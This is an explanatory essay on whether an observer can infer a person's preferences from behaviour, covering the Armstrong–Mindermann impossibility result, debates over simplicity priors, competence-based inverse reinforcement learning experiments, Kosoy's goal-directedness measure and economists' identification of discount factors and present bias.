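Ten bits is very little code. In a language that uses 8 bits per character, a line of twenty characters takes 160 bits, which corresponds to odds of about 10⁴⁸ to 1. A more compact language would need fewer bits. The odds depend only on the difference in length between two programs, so one extra line changes them by the same factor even when both programs are long enough to describe everything a person would ever do.

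A simplicity prior could therefore favour one direction very strongly, but we have no reason to trust that the direction is right. If a language has a built-in command for finding the largest value but not the smallest, a competent planner will usually be shorter than its negative. Control engineers often work with cost functions, which they minimise, and a language designed for them might only have a command for finding the smallest value. In that language, the shorter program may be the one in which the person seeks out whatever has the lowest reward, and a host who trusted it would serve the wrong dessert every day. We could avoid this mistake by choosing a language that favours competent planners, but that choice would be a normative assumption.

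A simplicity prior rules out neither direction, so the half-maximal bound on worst-case regret still holds. But the propositions don't show that *expected* regret is large, because that depends on the exact difference in complexity and on which pair is simpler.

### Is the sensible explanation more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann also make a stronger claim, Conjecture 9. They call a pair reasonable if it matches human judgements about what people want and how rational they are, and they conjecture that a reasonable pair is not close to the minimum complexity. If they are right, a simplicity prior will favour the degenerate pairs over reasonable ones. They offer no proof, because they would first need a formal definition of "reasonable", and they think such a definition would probably solve the whole problem.

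Part of their case is that human irrationality is very detailed. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. This is *anchoring*, the tendency to adjust a judgement towards a number one has just encountered. A reasonable pair has to give the size of the effect for every person and product, not just note that anchoring exists, and it has to explain why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People find it easy to judge each other, so they may not notice how much information such judgements contain.

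This shows that the reasonable pair is complex, but the policy is complex too. A complete policy specifies what each person would bid for chocolate after seeing each number, so it already contains the size of the anchoring effect. The reasonable pair's complexity therefore matters only if the pair needs information that the policy doesn't contain.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable decomposition of behaviour into preferences and rationality is complex, because people disagree about what counts as rational. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect how people describe their own values.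 Choosing one decomposition therefore means answering many questions that the behaviour leaves open. If there were twenty such questions, each with two equally plausible answers, specifying the answers would take 20 bits and make the reasonable decomposition about a million times less probable under a prior that favours simpler explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and haven't found one. They call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive, and it is the weakest part of their case. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so a short program that infers preferences could exist without anyone having found it.

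Armstrong restated the case in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* (2021), arguing that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, so the extra information must come from somewhere else. He illustrates this with an auction in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (2021). Suppose someone bids 3 for milk chocolate and 1 for dark chocolate, but bids a little more if the auctioneer has just mentioned a high number and a little less if it was a low one. (The numbers are only for illustration.) The effect of the auctioneer's number could be an anchoring bias, or the bidder could enjoy naming a price close to one they have just heard.

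The preference for milk chocolate is ambiguous too. The bidder might value milk chocolate at 3 and dark at 1, or they might value dark at 3 and milk at 1 but be swayed by the auctioneer's descriptions. If the word "sweet" adds 2 to their bid for milk chocolate and "sour" takes 2 off their bid for dark, the bids will be the same. The influence of these words could be a bias, or the words could really change how much the person enjoys the chocolate. Combining the two explanations of the number with the three explanations of the preference gives six planner-reward pairs, all with the same policy. None of the six assumes that the bidder systematically defeats their own wishes, yet the bids don't reveal which chocolate the bidder would like better without the descriptions.

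An obvious test is to let the bidder choose the number that the auctioneer mentions. Someone who enjoys naming prices close to that number should choose a low one, so that they can name a low price. Someone with an anchoring bias might choose the amount they meant to bid anyway, or pick a number at random. Armstrong replies that we could still describe the second person as fully rational by attributing to them a taste for choosing numbers that way. He thinks this sounds contrived only because we already assume a lot about people, such as that they want more money. He concludes that full rationality will always be a simpler explanation than a mixture of preferences and biases.

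The propositions don't support this conclusion, because they don't guarantee that full rationality is the simplest explanation. They guarantee only that any behaviour has a fully rational explanation at most c bits more complex than the simplest one, however many experiments we run. For example, a short rule about anchoring might account for the results of many different auctions. The reward function of a "fully rational" bidder would then have to contain the same rule to reproduce those results.

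### Could the sensible explanation be the simplest?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his AI forecasts, has made this objection in general terms. He suggests that the pair we would consider correct (his "intended pair") might be the simplest way to generate the policy. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly more complex, because the shortest way to build them would be to generate the intended pair first and copy its behaviour. Proposition 7 is compatible with this, since it shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity.

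Suppose our dessert eater faces a hundred other choices with two options each. On rested days they choose what they want, and on tired days they choose the opposite. A table of their behaviour would need 200 entries, one for each choice on each kind of day. A program for the intended pair could instead list the 100 things the person wants and add a rule that they do the opposite when tired. A program for the indifferent planner would need the same list and rule, plus an instruction to ignore the reward. A simplicity prior would therefore favour the intended pair over the indifferent one. But it might not favour the intended pair over its opposite, because a program could just as easily list what the person does on tired days and reverse it on rested ones.

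A standard identity for Kolmogorov complexity makes the disagreement precise. Because a planner-reward pair determines the policy, its complexity is, up to a small constant,

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*)

Here π* is the shortest program that generates the policy, and the last term is the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair when given π*. Conjecture 9 requires this term to be large for the intended pair, but Kokotajlo suggests it might be close to zero. The detail in human biases makes the left side large, but we can't infer the size of the last term from that. Disagreement about what is rational does bear on the last term, because it suggests that even someone who knew π* would need more information to pick out one particular pair.

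Armstrong answered Kokotajlo with an argument about biases. From the intended pair, we can work out how badly the person does by their own standards in every situation. With the degenerate pairs, the answer is trivial because the person either never loses anything or always does as badly as possible. The intended pair therefore has to contain both the policy and a complicated map of the person's mistakes. Armstrong compares it to a compressed file of two pictures, which must be larger than a compressed file of the first alone unless there is a simple way to derive the second from the first.

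Kokotajlo replied that this assumes what Armstrong needs to prove. If the shortest program for the policy works by running the intended planner on the intended reward function, we could read the map of mistakes directly from the program. Armstrong accepted that this was possible but thought that anyone who believed it should argue for it, since nobody had found a simple way to derive people's biases from their behaviour. The exchange ended without either of them estimating K(p, R | π*), so Conjecture 9 remains unproven.

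The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that if there are N decompositions of about the same complexity as the correct one, and correctness is unrelated to simplicity, the chance that the correct one is the simplest is about 1 in N. Kokotajlo objected that small differences in complexity still matter. Adding a pointless twist to a good theory always makes it longer, so a search for the simplest theory won't choose the twisted version.

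Both points matter, because the number of alternatives can grow as quickly as their individual probabilities shrink. An alternative that needs 10 extra bits is 1,024 times less probable than the original. But 10 bits can specify up to 1,024 such alternatives, so together they could be as probable as the original. Whether that does any harm depends on how many of them recommend a different dessert.

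### Would the same argument defeat physics?

Kokotajlo also argued that Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as a planner and a reward function combine to produce a policy. A degenerate explanation could have empty initial conditions and a single law stating that everything happens exactly as it does, or it could put the entire history of the universe in the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Both are almost as simple as the simplest explanation, for the same reason as in Proposition 7. Yet most people believe that simplicity helps physicists find the right laws.

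Armstrong replied that physicists mainly try to predict what happens, which is like finding the policy. With unlimited data and computing power they would be finished, whereas someone inferring preferences would still have to divide the policy into a planner and a reward function. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also want to know what *would* have happened in other circumstances. If the only law is that everything happens exactly as it does, publishing nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing. To get a sensible answer, physicists have to separate the laws from the initial conditions correctly.

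Shah agreed that simplicity alone probably wouldn't produce laws that could be used to answer such questions. But if it did work in physics, he thought, that would be because the universe really does follow simple laws that hold whatever the initial conditions, whereas he would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drove everything they did.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out a difference that doesn't depend on what is in people's heads. Physicists can see how the same laws act on a huge number of different inputs. A planner's input is a reward function, and a single person provides only one, so we never see what the same planner would have done with different wants. I find this the best reply to the comparison with physics, because it explains why a law that merely lists events is a poor competitor in physics, while an indifferent planner is a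 good one when we infer preferences.

Kokotajlo similarly objected that if simplicity can't distinguish a pair from its negative, it also can't distinguish a physical theory from a version with two reversals that cancel out. This is true but harmless in physics. Swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" for electric charge throughout a textbook would not change any prediction or anything engineers build. Reversing a reward function, however, changes what a host should serve.

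A reader, Veedrac, suggested comparing the simplicity of brains instead of planner-reward pairs. Even if a pair and its opposite are equally simple as mathematical functions, a brain that competently pursues good outcomes might be simpler than one that incompetently pursues bad ones. Armstrong replied in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that preferences are an interpretation we place on a person, not a fact about the world. Veedrac compared preferences to temperature. We could use larger numbers for hotter things or for colder things, and simplicity doesn't determine which, but some things really are hotter than others. Whether preferences are like this depends on whether a true decomposition exists. Veedrac's proposal also requires evidence about how brains work, while the propositions assume that we have only behaviour.

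Kokotajlo suspects that simplicity isn't enough, though he doesn't think Armstrong and Mindermann have shown this. He also describes a case in which it does seem to help. Someone says they care about the poor but gives little, conspicuously, and to ineffective charities. We could suppose that they do care and add a separate excuse for each fact, or that they want other people to think they care, which explains all of this. Most of us would choose the second explanation because it is simpler.

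Both explanations of the donor assume that people usually do things that serve their purposes. Neither involves a donor who wants to harm the poor and keeps failing, or one who wants nothing at all. Armstrong told Kokotajlo that two bits of information would be enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs, but that other pairs, almost as bad, would then take their place. Excluding all of those, he said, would amount to specifying the right pair by hand. He is more hopeful in *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, where he guesses that we probably need only a few assumptions, though perhaps more than some optimists believe. The donor example suggests that one of these assumptions should be that people are at least roughly competent.

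## What follows if people are assumed to be roughly competent?

Most of us believe that people usually get a fair part of what they want. To find out how much this belief is worth, we have to put a number on it. Call a person *ε-competent* if their regret under their true reward function R* is at most ε:

Reg(π, R*)(s) ≤ ε

The definition allows any kind of mistake, including those caused by habits, false beliefs or bad moods, as long as the person loses no more than ε in reward overall. An observer who makes this assumption can rule out every reward function under which the person would be losing more than that.

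Suppose our dessert eater is now tired only one day in five and still eats fruit when rested and cake when tired. The table gives their average regret per day under the reward functions from the earlier example.

| Reward function | What it rewards | Regret per day |
|---|---|---|
| R_π | whatever the person does | 0 |
| 0 | nothing | 0 |
| R_F | fruit every day | 0.2 |
| −R_F | cake every day | 0.8 |
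| −R_π | whatever the person doesn't do | 1 |

An observer who sets ε at 0.3 a day can discard the last two rows, but the first three still imply different choices about what to serve on a tired day.

### Which way a preference points

Let D be the difference between the best and worst total reward that any policy can achieve under R. If the person has regret x under R, they have regret D − x under −R. This is the identity behind the half-maximal regret bound, but here it helps the observer. If R and −R both fit, then x ≤ ε and D − x ≤ ε, and adding the two inequalities gives

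D ≤ 2ε.

A reward function and its opposite can therefore both fit only when little is at stake. For R_F the gap D is 1 a day, so the observer can confuse it with −R_F only if ε is at least 0.5. Our dessert eater had exactly that regret when they were tired every other day, so their choices did not show whether they wanted fruit or cake. Even when both fit, mistaking one for the other lowers the reward by at most D, and so by at most 2ε.

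We can also avoid choosing a value for ε by assuming that the person does better than halfway between the worst and the best they could achieve. The same behavior would score worse than halfway under the opposite reward function, so the observer can reject that function. This settles the direction of any preference, however small the stakes.

This assumption is weak. Unless the person is exactly halfway between the worst and best outcomes, it rules out one reward function from every opposite pair, so half of all reward functions remain. Many of these reverse part of what the person wants. Suppose that crossing the road safely is worth 100 a day and eating the right dessert is worth 1. Someone who crosses safely but always eats the wrong dessert is still 99% of the way from the worst outcome to the best. The observer can be sure that this person wants to cross safely, but can't tell which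 dessert they want.

An observer who wants to learn someone's dessert preferences therefore has to assume that the person is competent at choosing desserts. This is a stronger and less certain assumption than competence over a whole life, since people who are careful in traffic may choose desserts badly. Still, the broader assumption settles the direction of the preferences that matter most, and leaves open only those where a mistake would do the least harm.

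### Copying puts a limit on the loss

If the person's policy has regret at most ε, so does a machine that follows the same policy in the same environment. The machine can do this without inferring a reward function or identifying which of the person's choices are mistakes.

This is enough to get below the half-maximal bound. With dessert rewards between 0 and 1, a host can lose at most 1 a day, and the bound says that any policy's worst-case loss is at least 0.5. A host who copies a person with an ε of 0.3 can lose at most 0.3. But if ε is half the maximum or more, copying gives the host no better guarantee than before.

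### Habits start to look like wishes

Assuming competence helps much less in identifying a single reward function. The person has no regret under R_π or under a flat reward function, which values everything equally, so both satisfy the regret bound for any ε, including zero.

The regret bound also depends on the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward halves the regret, so shrinking any reward function far enough, even −R_F, brings the person's regret under it below ε. A fixed ε is therefore meaningful only if the units are fixed too. Measuring regret as a share of D avoids this problem, but R_π still satisfies the bound.

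The assumption also favours some of the remaining explanations over others. At an ε of 0.3, the observer can still believe that the dessert eater wants fruit and lapses when tired, but an ε of 0.1 rules out that explanation and leaves R_π. The more competent we assume people to be, the more of their habits we have to interpret as what they want rather than as lapses.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumed a high enough level of competence would have to conclude that the student enjoys losing sleep in pursuit of deadlines and then missing them. The better explanation is that people tend to underestimate how long their work will take,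 but a general assumption of competence doesn't include this fact about the planner.

### What copying cannot do

R_π also shows why assuming competence alone never justifies trying to do better than the person. Under R_π, the person's policy is the only optimal one, so a host who departs from it does worse. Serving fruit on tired days gains an average of 0.2 a day if the person wants fruit and loses 0.2 a day if they want what they usually have. Since R_π always fits, no departure is certain to be an improvement. A host with good reason to think R_π unlikely might still take the risk, but that reason can't come from the assumption of competence.

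In a new environment, the observer may have no behavior to copy. Suppose someone always takes cake from a counter that also has fruit and ice cream, and the cake runs out. They may like ice cream almost as much as cake and hate fruit, or the other way round. Taking the cake had zero regret under both reward functions, and the observer has never seen them choose between fruit and ice cream. The observer could look up the answer in a full policy covering every possible counter, but real records cover only situations that people have been in. People may also be less competent in a new environment. Someone who chooses well in a familiar bakery may choose badly in a foreign one, and copying them there would no longer keep the regret below ε.

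### An early test with simulated people

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn a person's biases and wants together if it started by assuming the person was competent. They used simulated people so they could compare the inferred rewards with the true ones.

Each simulated person moved around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. A move sometimes failed and sent the person sideways. One type of person planned perfectly, and five had a bias:

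- The *naive* type was tempted by small rewards close at hand and didn't see the temptation coming.
- The *sophisticated* type had the same weakness but knew it, and took a longer route to avoid temptation.
- The *myopic* type couldn't see distant rewards at all.
- The *overconfident* type underestimated the risk of slipping into a penalty.
- The *underconfident* type overestimated it and took long detours.

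Each of the six also had a version that chose noisily, which made twelve in all.

The program received 8,000 demonstrations and no rewards. It represented the planner as a neural network whose structure imitates step-by-step planning, and it could adjust both the network and its reward estimates until together they predicted the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues assumed that the person plans the same way on every grid, but they point out that this assumption doesn't settle the direction of the rewards.

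The program therefore started from the assumption that the person was roughly competent. It first generated its own grids and rewards, worked out what a perfect planner would do, and trained a network to imitate that planner. It then held the network fixed and looked for rewards under which the person's demonstrations made sense. Finally, it adjusted the network and the rewards together, which allowed it to learn how the person differed from a perfect planner.

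To score the result, Shah and colleagues computed the best policy for the inferred rewards and measured how much *true* reward it earned, as a percentage of the maximum. They also measured how often the program correctly predicted the person's moves after the walls changed but the rewards stayed in place. The averages over all twelve types were as follows.

| Starting point | True reward earned | Moves predicted |
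|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal planner | 86% | 61% |
| No assumption of competence | 3% | 69% |

The program that contained almost no information about what people wanted made better predictions for all twelve types. This experiment illustrates Christiano's argument about prediction. Anyone who chose between the two programs by testing their predictions would have chosen the one that was useless for inferring preferences.

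The 3% score doesn't quite fit the theory, which might lead us to expect the program to infer the opposite of the true rewards. A program that did so would have headed for the penalties and scored well below zero. The reported score and its margin of error were also identical for all twelve types. Unless the table contains a mistake, the inferred rewards led to equally poor results whichever type the program was watching. It looks more as if the program failed to learn anything about what people want than as if it learned the reverse.

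A near-optimal starting point also differs from assuming that regret is at most ε, because nothing in the later training stopped the network from drifting towards an incompetent planner. It evidently didn't drift far in these experiments, but all the simulated people were trying to reach the rewards. Shah and colleagues didn't test the method on anyone who mostly failed.

Using a neural network also lowered the program's score. For the perfect planner without noise, the program earned 98% of the maximum with an exact planning calculation, but only 87% with a network trained on tasks with known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss dwarfed the benefit of learning people's biases. That is true for people who plan almost perfectly, because the exact calculation's assumption about them is nearly right. Over all twelve types, however, the exact calculation averaged only 72%, and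 it earned just 9% from demonstrations by people who were noisy but otherwise unbiased. The learned planner with the near-optimal start earned 91% from the same people.

Prediction accuracy was again a poor measure of how well a program had inferred preferences. The exact calculation that earned 98% predicted only about a quarter of the perfect planner's moves. Several moves are often equally good, so a program can infer someone's destination correctly and still predict the wrong first step.

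### Several people, each competent at something

Shah and colleagues used competence as a starting point for learning. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use it as a constraint, much like the definition at the start of this section. They consider several people who share a true reward function but differ in skill. The observer sets a limit ε_k on each person k's regret and keeps only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit. All rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes the units.

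Each additional person adds a constraint, so the set of candidates can only shrink or stay the same. It is certain to shrink if the new person does something that nobody else did and the observer declares a small enough ε for them. At the dessert counter, for example, the ice cream could be worth very little if nobody has ordered it. Once someone we believe to be competent orders it, it can't be much worse than the other desserts.

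Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining candidates are close to the rewards that make the truly best policy optimal under either of two conditions. The first is that some mixture of the people's behaviour is nearly optimal and the limits are small. The second is that each seriously wrong reward function is contradicted by at least one person's behaviour, and this doesn't require anyone to be nearly optimal.

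The main experiment illustrates how this can happen. On a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, each simulated person knows one shortcut and walks the long way round elsewhere. An observer who sees only the first person might think that person enjoys the long walk past the second shortcut. But the second person takes that shortcut. If the walk were very enjoyable, the second person would lose more than their declared ε by skipping it, so an observer who sees both people can reject that explanation.

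Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal when judged by the inferred rewards. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one person to 0.043 with twenty, even though each person still knew only one shortcut. With a standard method based on noisy rationality, it barely changed, going from 0.564 to 0.550. Kim and colleagues explain that methods of this type tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often. If nineteen people out of twenty walk past a shortcut, such a method will assign a high reward to walking past it. This treats a habit as a preference, and adding more people with the same habit strengthens the mistake.

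A flat reward function would get a perfect score of 0 on this measure. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that flat rewards always satisfy their constraints, so they choose the candidate reward function that puts the largest gap between the average demonstrator and some policy the observer believes to be much worse, such as acting at random. This rule is another assumption about competence, and a sensible one. It excludes the flat reward function whenever some other candidate favours the demonstrators over the bad policy.

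In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems that called for five tools, such as addition and division. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. They then checked how often the trained model preferred a correct answer to one that was nearly correct. With the feasible-set method, it did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The noisy-rationality method averaged 32%, below the 50% that a flat reward function would get.

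The method requires us to declare each limit ε in advance, and the same behaviour can lead to different conclusions under different limits. Suppose we treat our dessert eater as two people, one rested and one tired, who have the same tastes. If we declare that the rested one makes no mistakes and the tired one may make large ones, fruit must be at least as good as cake. If we declare the reverse, cake must be at least as good as fruit. If we declare that neither makes mistakes, the two desserts must be equally good.

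Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them gradually, while checking how well the inferred rewards perform and how badly they violate the constraints. Limits that are too generous exclude too little, but tightening them too far can exclude the truth. Checking performance requires an independent way to recognise a good result. If people's behaviour is all we have, we can't tell whether a tighter limit has removed a false explanation or the true one.

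### People who are still learning

One person's competence can also change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers an observer watching someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries many genres before discovering that they like thrillers most. The viewer's early choices are poor evidence of their tastes. The paper assumes only that the viewer's average regret per choice eventually falls to zero, a property called *no-regret* learning, so in effect ε starts large and shrinks.

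Under this assumption, the observer can still do well by copying the person. After each choice, the observer guesses a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person has just chosen and 0 to everything else. Anyone who acts on this guess repeats the person's last choice, and so makes the same mistakes one step later. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person's total regret after T choices is at most f(T), the observer's total regret is at most 1 + f(T). For example, if the person's total regret after 10,000 choices is at most 100, the observer's is at most 101, or about 0.01 per choice. When the choices happen in different situations, the extra regret is at most 1 for each situation.

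The guessed reward function changes whenever the viewer picks a different film, so it is not a serious account of what they want. The paper proves that an observer can't always do better. Someone who chooses the same film every time would have no regret whether they valued only that film or valued all films equally. The observer's guess must be far from at least one of these two reward functions, however long they watch. A no-regret learner's choices reveal which option is best but need not reveal anything about the rest, so they are of little use when the best option is no longer available.

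Noisy choices reveal more. Suppose that the person is noisily rational with a known β, and that their beliefs about their own tastes become accurate over time. The observer can then count how often the person chooses each option and calculate

R(a) = (1/β) · (ln p(a) − average of ln p over all options),

where p(a) is the share of choices that went to a. For someone who takes cake 80% of the time, β = 1 gives 0.69 for cake and −0.69 for fruit, the same gap of 1.39 as in the first dessert example. Mistakes from the early period become a smaller and smaller share of the total, so if the person learns fast enough, the average error shrinks towards zero. The observer then knows how all the options compare, including the ones the person seldom picks.

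This much stronger result comes from a much stronger assumption. No-regret learning limits only how much the person loses, while noisy rationality also fixes the form of their mistakes. The formula would still treat a lasting habit η as a taste for cake.

### Goals that are hard to serve

None of this rules out R_π, which looks contrived but belongs to a pair almost as simple as the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann's result, however, measures the simplicity of the planner and the reward function together. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a programme for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, Vanessa Kosoy (2023) compares the simplicity of the goal with the difficulty of serving it, and argues that this can reveal goals from behaviour alone.

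For a person with policy π, the score of a reward function R is roughly

score(R) = K(π′) − K(R),

where π′ is the *simplest* policy that earns at least as much as π does under R, and K is Kolmogorov complexity. A goal scores well if it is short to state and if nothing simple could serve it as well as the person does. The best candidates for what the person wants are the goals with the highest scores.

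Suppose, for example, that stating the rules of chess and the goal of winning takes 10,000 bits, and the shortest program that can match a certain grandmaster takes a million. The goal of winning then scores the difference, 990,000. The goal of playing exactly the moves this grandmaster plays scores about zero, because stating it takes about as many bits as a program that plays them. A flat reward function also scores about zero, because the simplest policy maximizes it. The goal of losing scores no better, because a very simple program can lose at least as often as a grandmaster does.

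The example needs a limit on running time. With unlimited time, a short program could search through every possible game and play perfectly, so the goal of winning would score almost nothing. Kosoy avoids this problem in theory by judging policies over a mixture of all computable environments, for which no program can calculate the best policy. That makes the definition unusable in practice, and Kosoy expects to replace it with one that accounts for limited computing power. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers a related but more practical measure of how far behaviour serves a goal. It adapts a method from inverse reinforcement learning and gives algorithms for calculating the measure.

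Kosoy's criterion doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because it doesn't allow every planner. Its definition includes competence, since only goals that the person serves well qualify. Unlike the limit on regret, it also provides a reason to prefer some of those goals to R_π.

The reason is strongest when the person is very good at something difficult. Our dessert eater gets fruit on four days out of five, but "always eat fruit" is a shorter policy that does better. Wanting fruit therefore scores close to zero, about the same as wanting nothing. Mistakes lower the score further because they make the person easier to match. Kosoy expects the inferred goal to be unstable for things that are barely agents, and says there is no standard way to attribute a goal to a rock.

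Even a perfect agent's behavior may fit more than one goal. Kosoy conjectured that if one policy is perfect for two goals, they must agree locally, up to a positive rescaling and an added constant. This would have settled the direction of the agent's preferences and most of the detail. A later note in the article marks the conjecture as false in its original form, though a modified version might still be true.

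A machine that could identify a person's goal would still have trouble outperforming them. Kosoy expects the inference to become accurate only as the person approaches perfection, when there is nothing left to improve. For anyone less than perfect, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out what the machine gains by pursuing it more skilfully. Kosoy therefore suggests giving the machine an advantage the person lacks, such as more actions to choose from, more information or a faster computer.

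## What can be recovered when the form of the bias is known?

The assumption that people are competent limits how much they lose through their mistakes, but not what kind of mistakes they make. If we instead know how a person plans, except for a few parameters such as their discount rate, we have to infer those parameters and the reward function together from the same behaviour.

### Counting the unknowns

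Suppose a noisily rational person faces 10 states with 3 actions in each, and β is fixed at 1. The person's policy gives an observer two free numbers for each state, or 20 in total, from which to infer 301 unknowns. These unknowns are 30 rewards, a discount factor, and 270 numbers that describe the person's beliefs about where each action leads. For each of the 30 combinations of state and action, the person assigns probabilities to 10 possible next states, which takes 9 free numbers.

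Economists usually close the gap with three assumptions.

| Assumption | Unknowns removed | Unknowns left |
|---|---|---|
| The person's beliefs match the real probabilities | 270 | 31 |
| The discount factor is known | 1 | 30 |
| One action in each state has a known reward | 10 | 20 |

The first assumption, called *rational expectations*, lets the observer estimate the person's beliefs from records of what actually followed each action. For the second, researchers typically pick a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95. They have to, because Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that choices alone can't determine it. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, restate the result in a strong form. Once the other two assumptions are in place, exactly one set of rewards explains the choices perfectly for each discount factor,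 so a patient person and a shortsighted one can behave identically if they want different things.

The third assumption is needed because a degenerate reward function survives the first two. Rawat and Rust point out that the observer can always set

R(s,a) = ln π(a|s),

so that each action is worth the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For someone who eats cake 80% of the time, cake is worth −0.22 and fruit −1.61, which gives the usual gap of 1.39. Under these rewards every state is equally valuable, so the person never has a reason to think ahead. This is the noisy counterpart of R_π, and it fits any noisily rational person, however far ahead they really plan.

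### An action with an assumed reward

The action whose reward the observer assumes is the *reference action*. Let Q(s,a) be the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) the long-run value of being in s. Kang proves in three steps that a reference action r, with its reward set to 0, makes all the other rewards identifiable:

1. The difference in log probability between any action and the reference action equals the difference in their Q values, just as it did for cake and fruit.
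2. The reference action brings no immediate reward, so its Q value comes entirely from what follows. This gives one equation for each state, V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − ln π(r|s), where s′ is the state that the reference action leads to. The equations have a unique solution because γ is less than 1.
3. Subtracting the discounted value of what follows from each Q value leaves the immediate reward.

In the second step, a state's value rises as the person chooses the reference action less often. If someone rarely walks past a shop without going in, the shop must offer something good.

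In the earlier bakery example, potential shaping could change the reward for eating cake from 2 to −8 without affecting behaviour. If the person can also go home from the bakery empty-handed, and we assume that this is worth 0, the observer can reject the shaped rewards because they would make going home worth −10.

But suppose that leaving a shop without buying anything is embarrassing, and so is worth −1. An observer who assumes it is worth 0 will compensate by raising every reward inside the bakery by 1 and lowering the reward for walking in by 0.9. Cake, which is really worth 2 to the person, then seems to be worth 3. The observer still predicts every visit to the bakery perfectly, but will be wrong if someone starts a delivery service that costs 2.5 in the same units. The observer expects the person to gain 0.5 from every order, when they would actually lose 0.5 and so won't use the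 service.

Kang calls the assumption about the reference action a normalization and not a restriction, since it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can explain. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", since a wrong choice can lead to false predictions about new circumstances. Both descriptions are accurate. Because the model can explain the same behaviour either way, no behaviour in the original environment could reveal the mistake. The assumption is safest where the observer can look the value up. In Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, the reference action was replacing the engine, and the price of an engine is known.

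### Finding out how much the future counts

To infer γ instead of assuming it, economists look for something that changes a person's future without changing their reward today. The assumption that today's reward stays the same is called an *exclusion restriction*.

Abbring and Daljord give an example from Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug insurance program. In one set of data, patients paid 25% of the cost while their yearly spending was between $275 and $2,510, then the full cost until it reached $5,726. A patient who ignores the future will cut back only after crossing the $2,510 threshold, while one who thinks ahead will start cutting back before reaching it. The exclusion restriction is that a given prescription is worth the same to the patient at either of two spending levels below the threshold, so any difference in purchases must come from concern about later costs.

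For example, suppose a bakery closes for good after Saturday. Walking past is the reference action, worth 0. On Saturday, a customer has a 50% chance of walking past without a voucher for a free cake and a 10% chance with one. Nothing comes after Saturday, so its value is −ln 0.5 = 0.69 without a voucher and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 with one, a difference of 1.61. On Friday, the bakery sometimes gives a voucher to anyone who buys a cake. The cake tastes the same either way, but the offer raises the customer's chance of buying one from 50% to 69%. This raises their log odds of buying by 0.80, so γ = 0.80/1.61 = 0.5.

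The calculation is easy because Saturday's value doesn't depend on γ. In a longer problem it does, because Saturday's value includes Sunday's, and Abbring and Daljord prove that several discount factors may then fit. They construct a case with three states and two actions in which discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both explain the same response. Both fit because caring little about a future in which much is at stake can have the same effect on choices as caring a lot about a future in which little is at stake. A reward ten steps away keeps 60% of its value with a discount factor of 0.95, but 0.002% with 0.34.

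An exclusion restriction therefore narrows γ to a list of isolated values, and the list is finite if we can rule out values very close to 1. Several restrictions can shorten the list, because the true γ has to satisfy all of them. If one action resets the situation, as replacing an engine does, a single restriction can leave only one value.

An exclusion restriction, unlike a reference action, can conflict with the data. If no discount factor satisfies it, the observer knows that some part of the model is wrong. But all these results assume that the form of the noise is known. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang showing that if the noise could have almost any distribution, every discount factor from 0 to 1 fits the data again.

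### People who change their minds

Under ordinary discounting, the passage of time alone never changes which of two plans a person prefers, but experiments suggest that people put extra weight on the present. A simple model of this *present bias* gives successive rewards weights of 1, κγ, κγ² and so on, where γ is the ordinary discount factor and κ is an additional discount on everything that isn't immediate. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that finding both κ and γ requires at least two exclusion restrictions. With three periods, a restriction in the second period identifies κγ, the weight on the only period still to come. A restriction in the first period, when two periods are still to come, helps to separate κ from γ.

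Knowing exactly how a person discounts may still not be enough to recover their preferences. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies *hyperbolic* discounting, which in the simplest case gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). In the paper's example, a person can buy a gym membership, which is worth −1, then exercise, worth −16, and then enjoy the benefits, worth 30. Going home at any point is worth 0. Before buying the membership, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they prefer it to going home. Once they are in the gym, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather leave.

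The person's behavior depends on whether they foresee this. Shah and colleagues' naive planner buys the membership and then goes home, while their sophisticated planner never buys it. A *resolute* planner sticks to the original plan and exercises.

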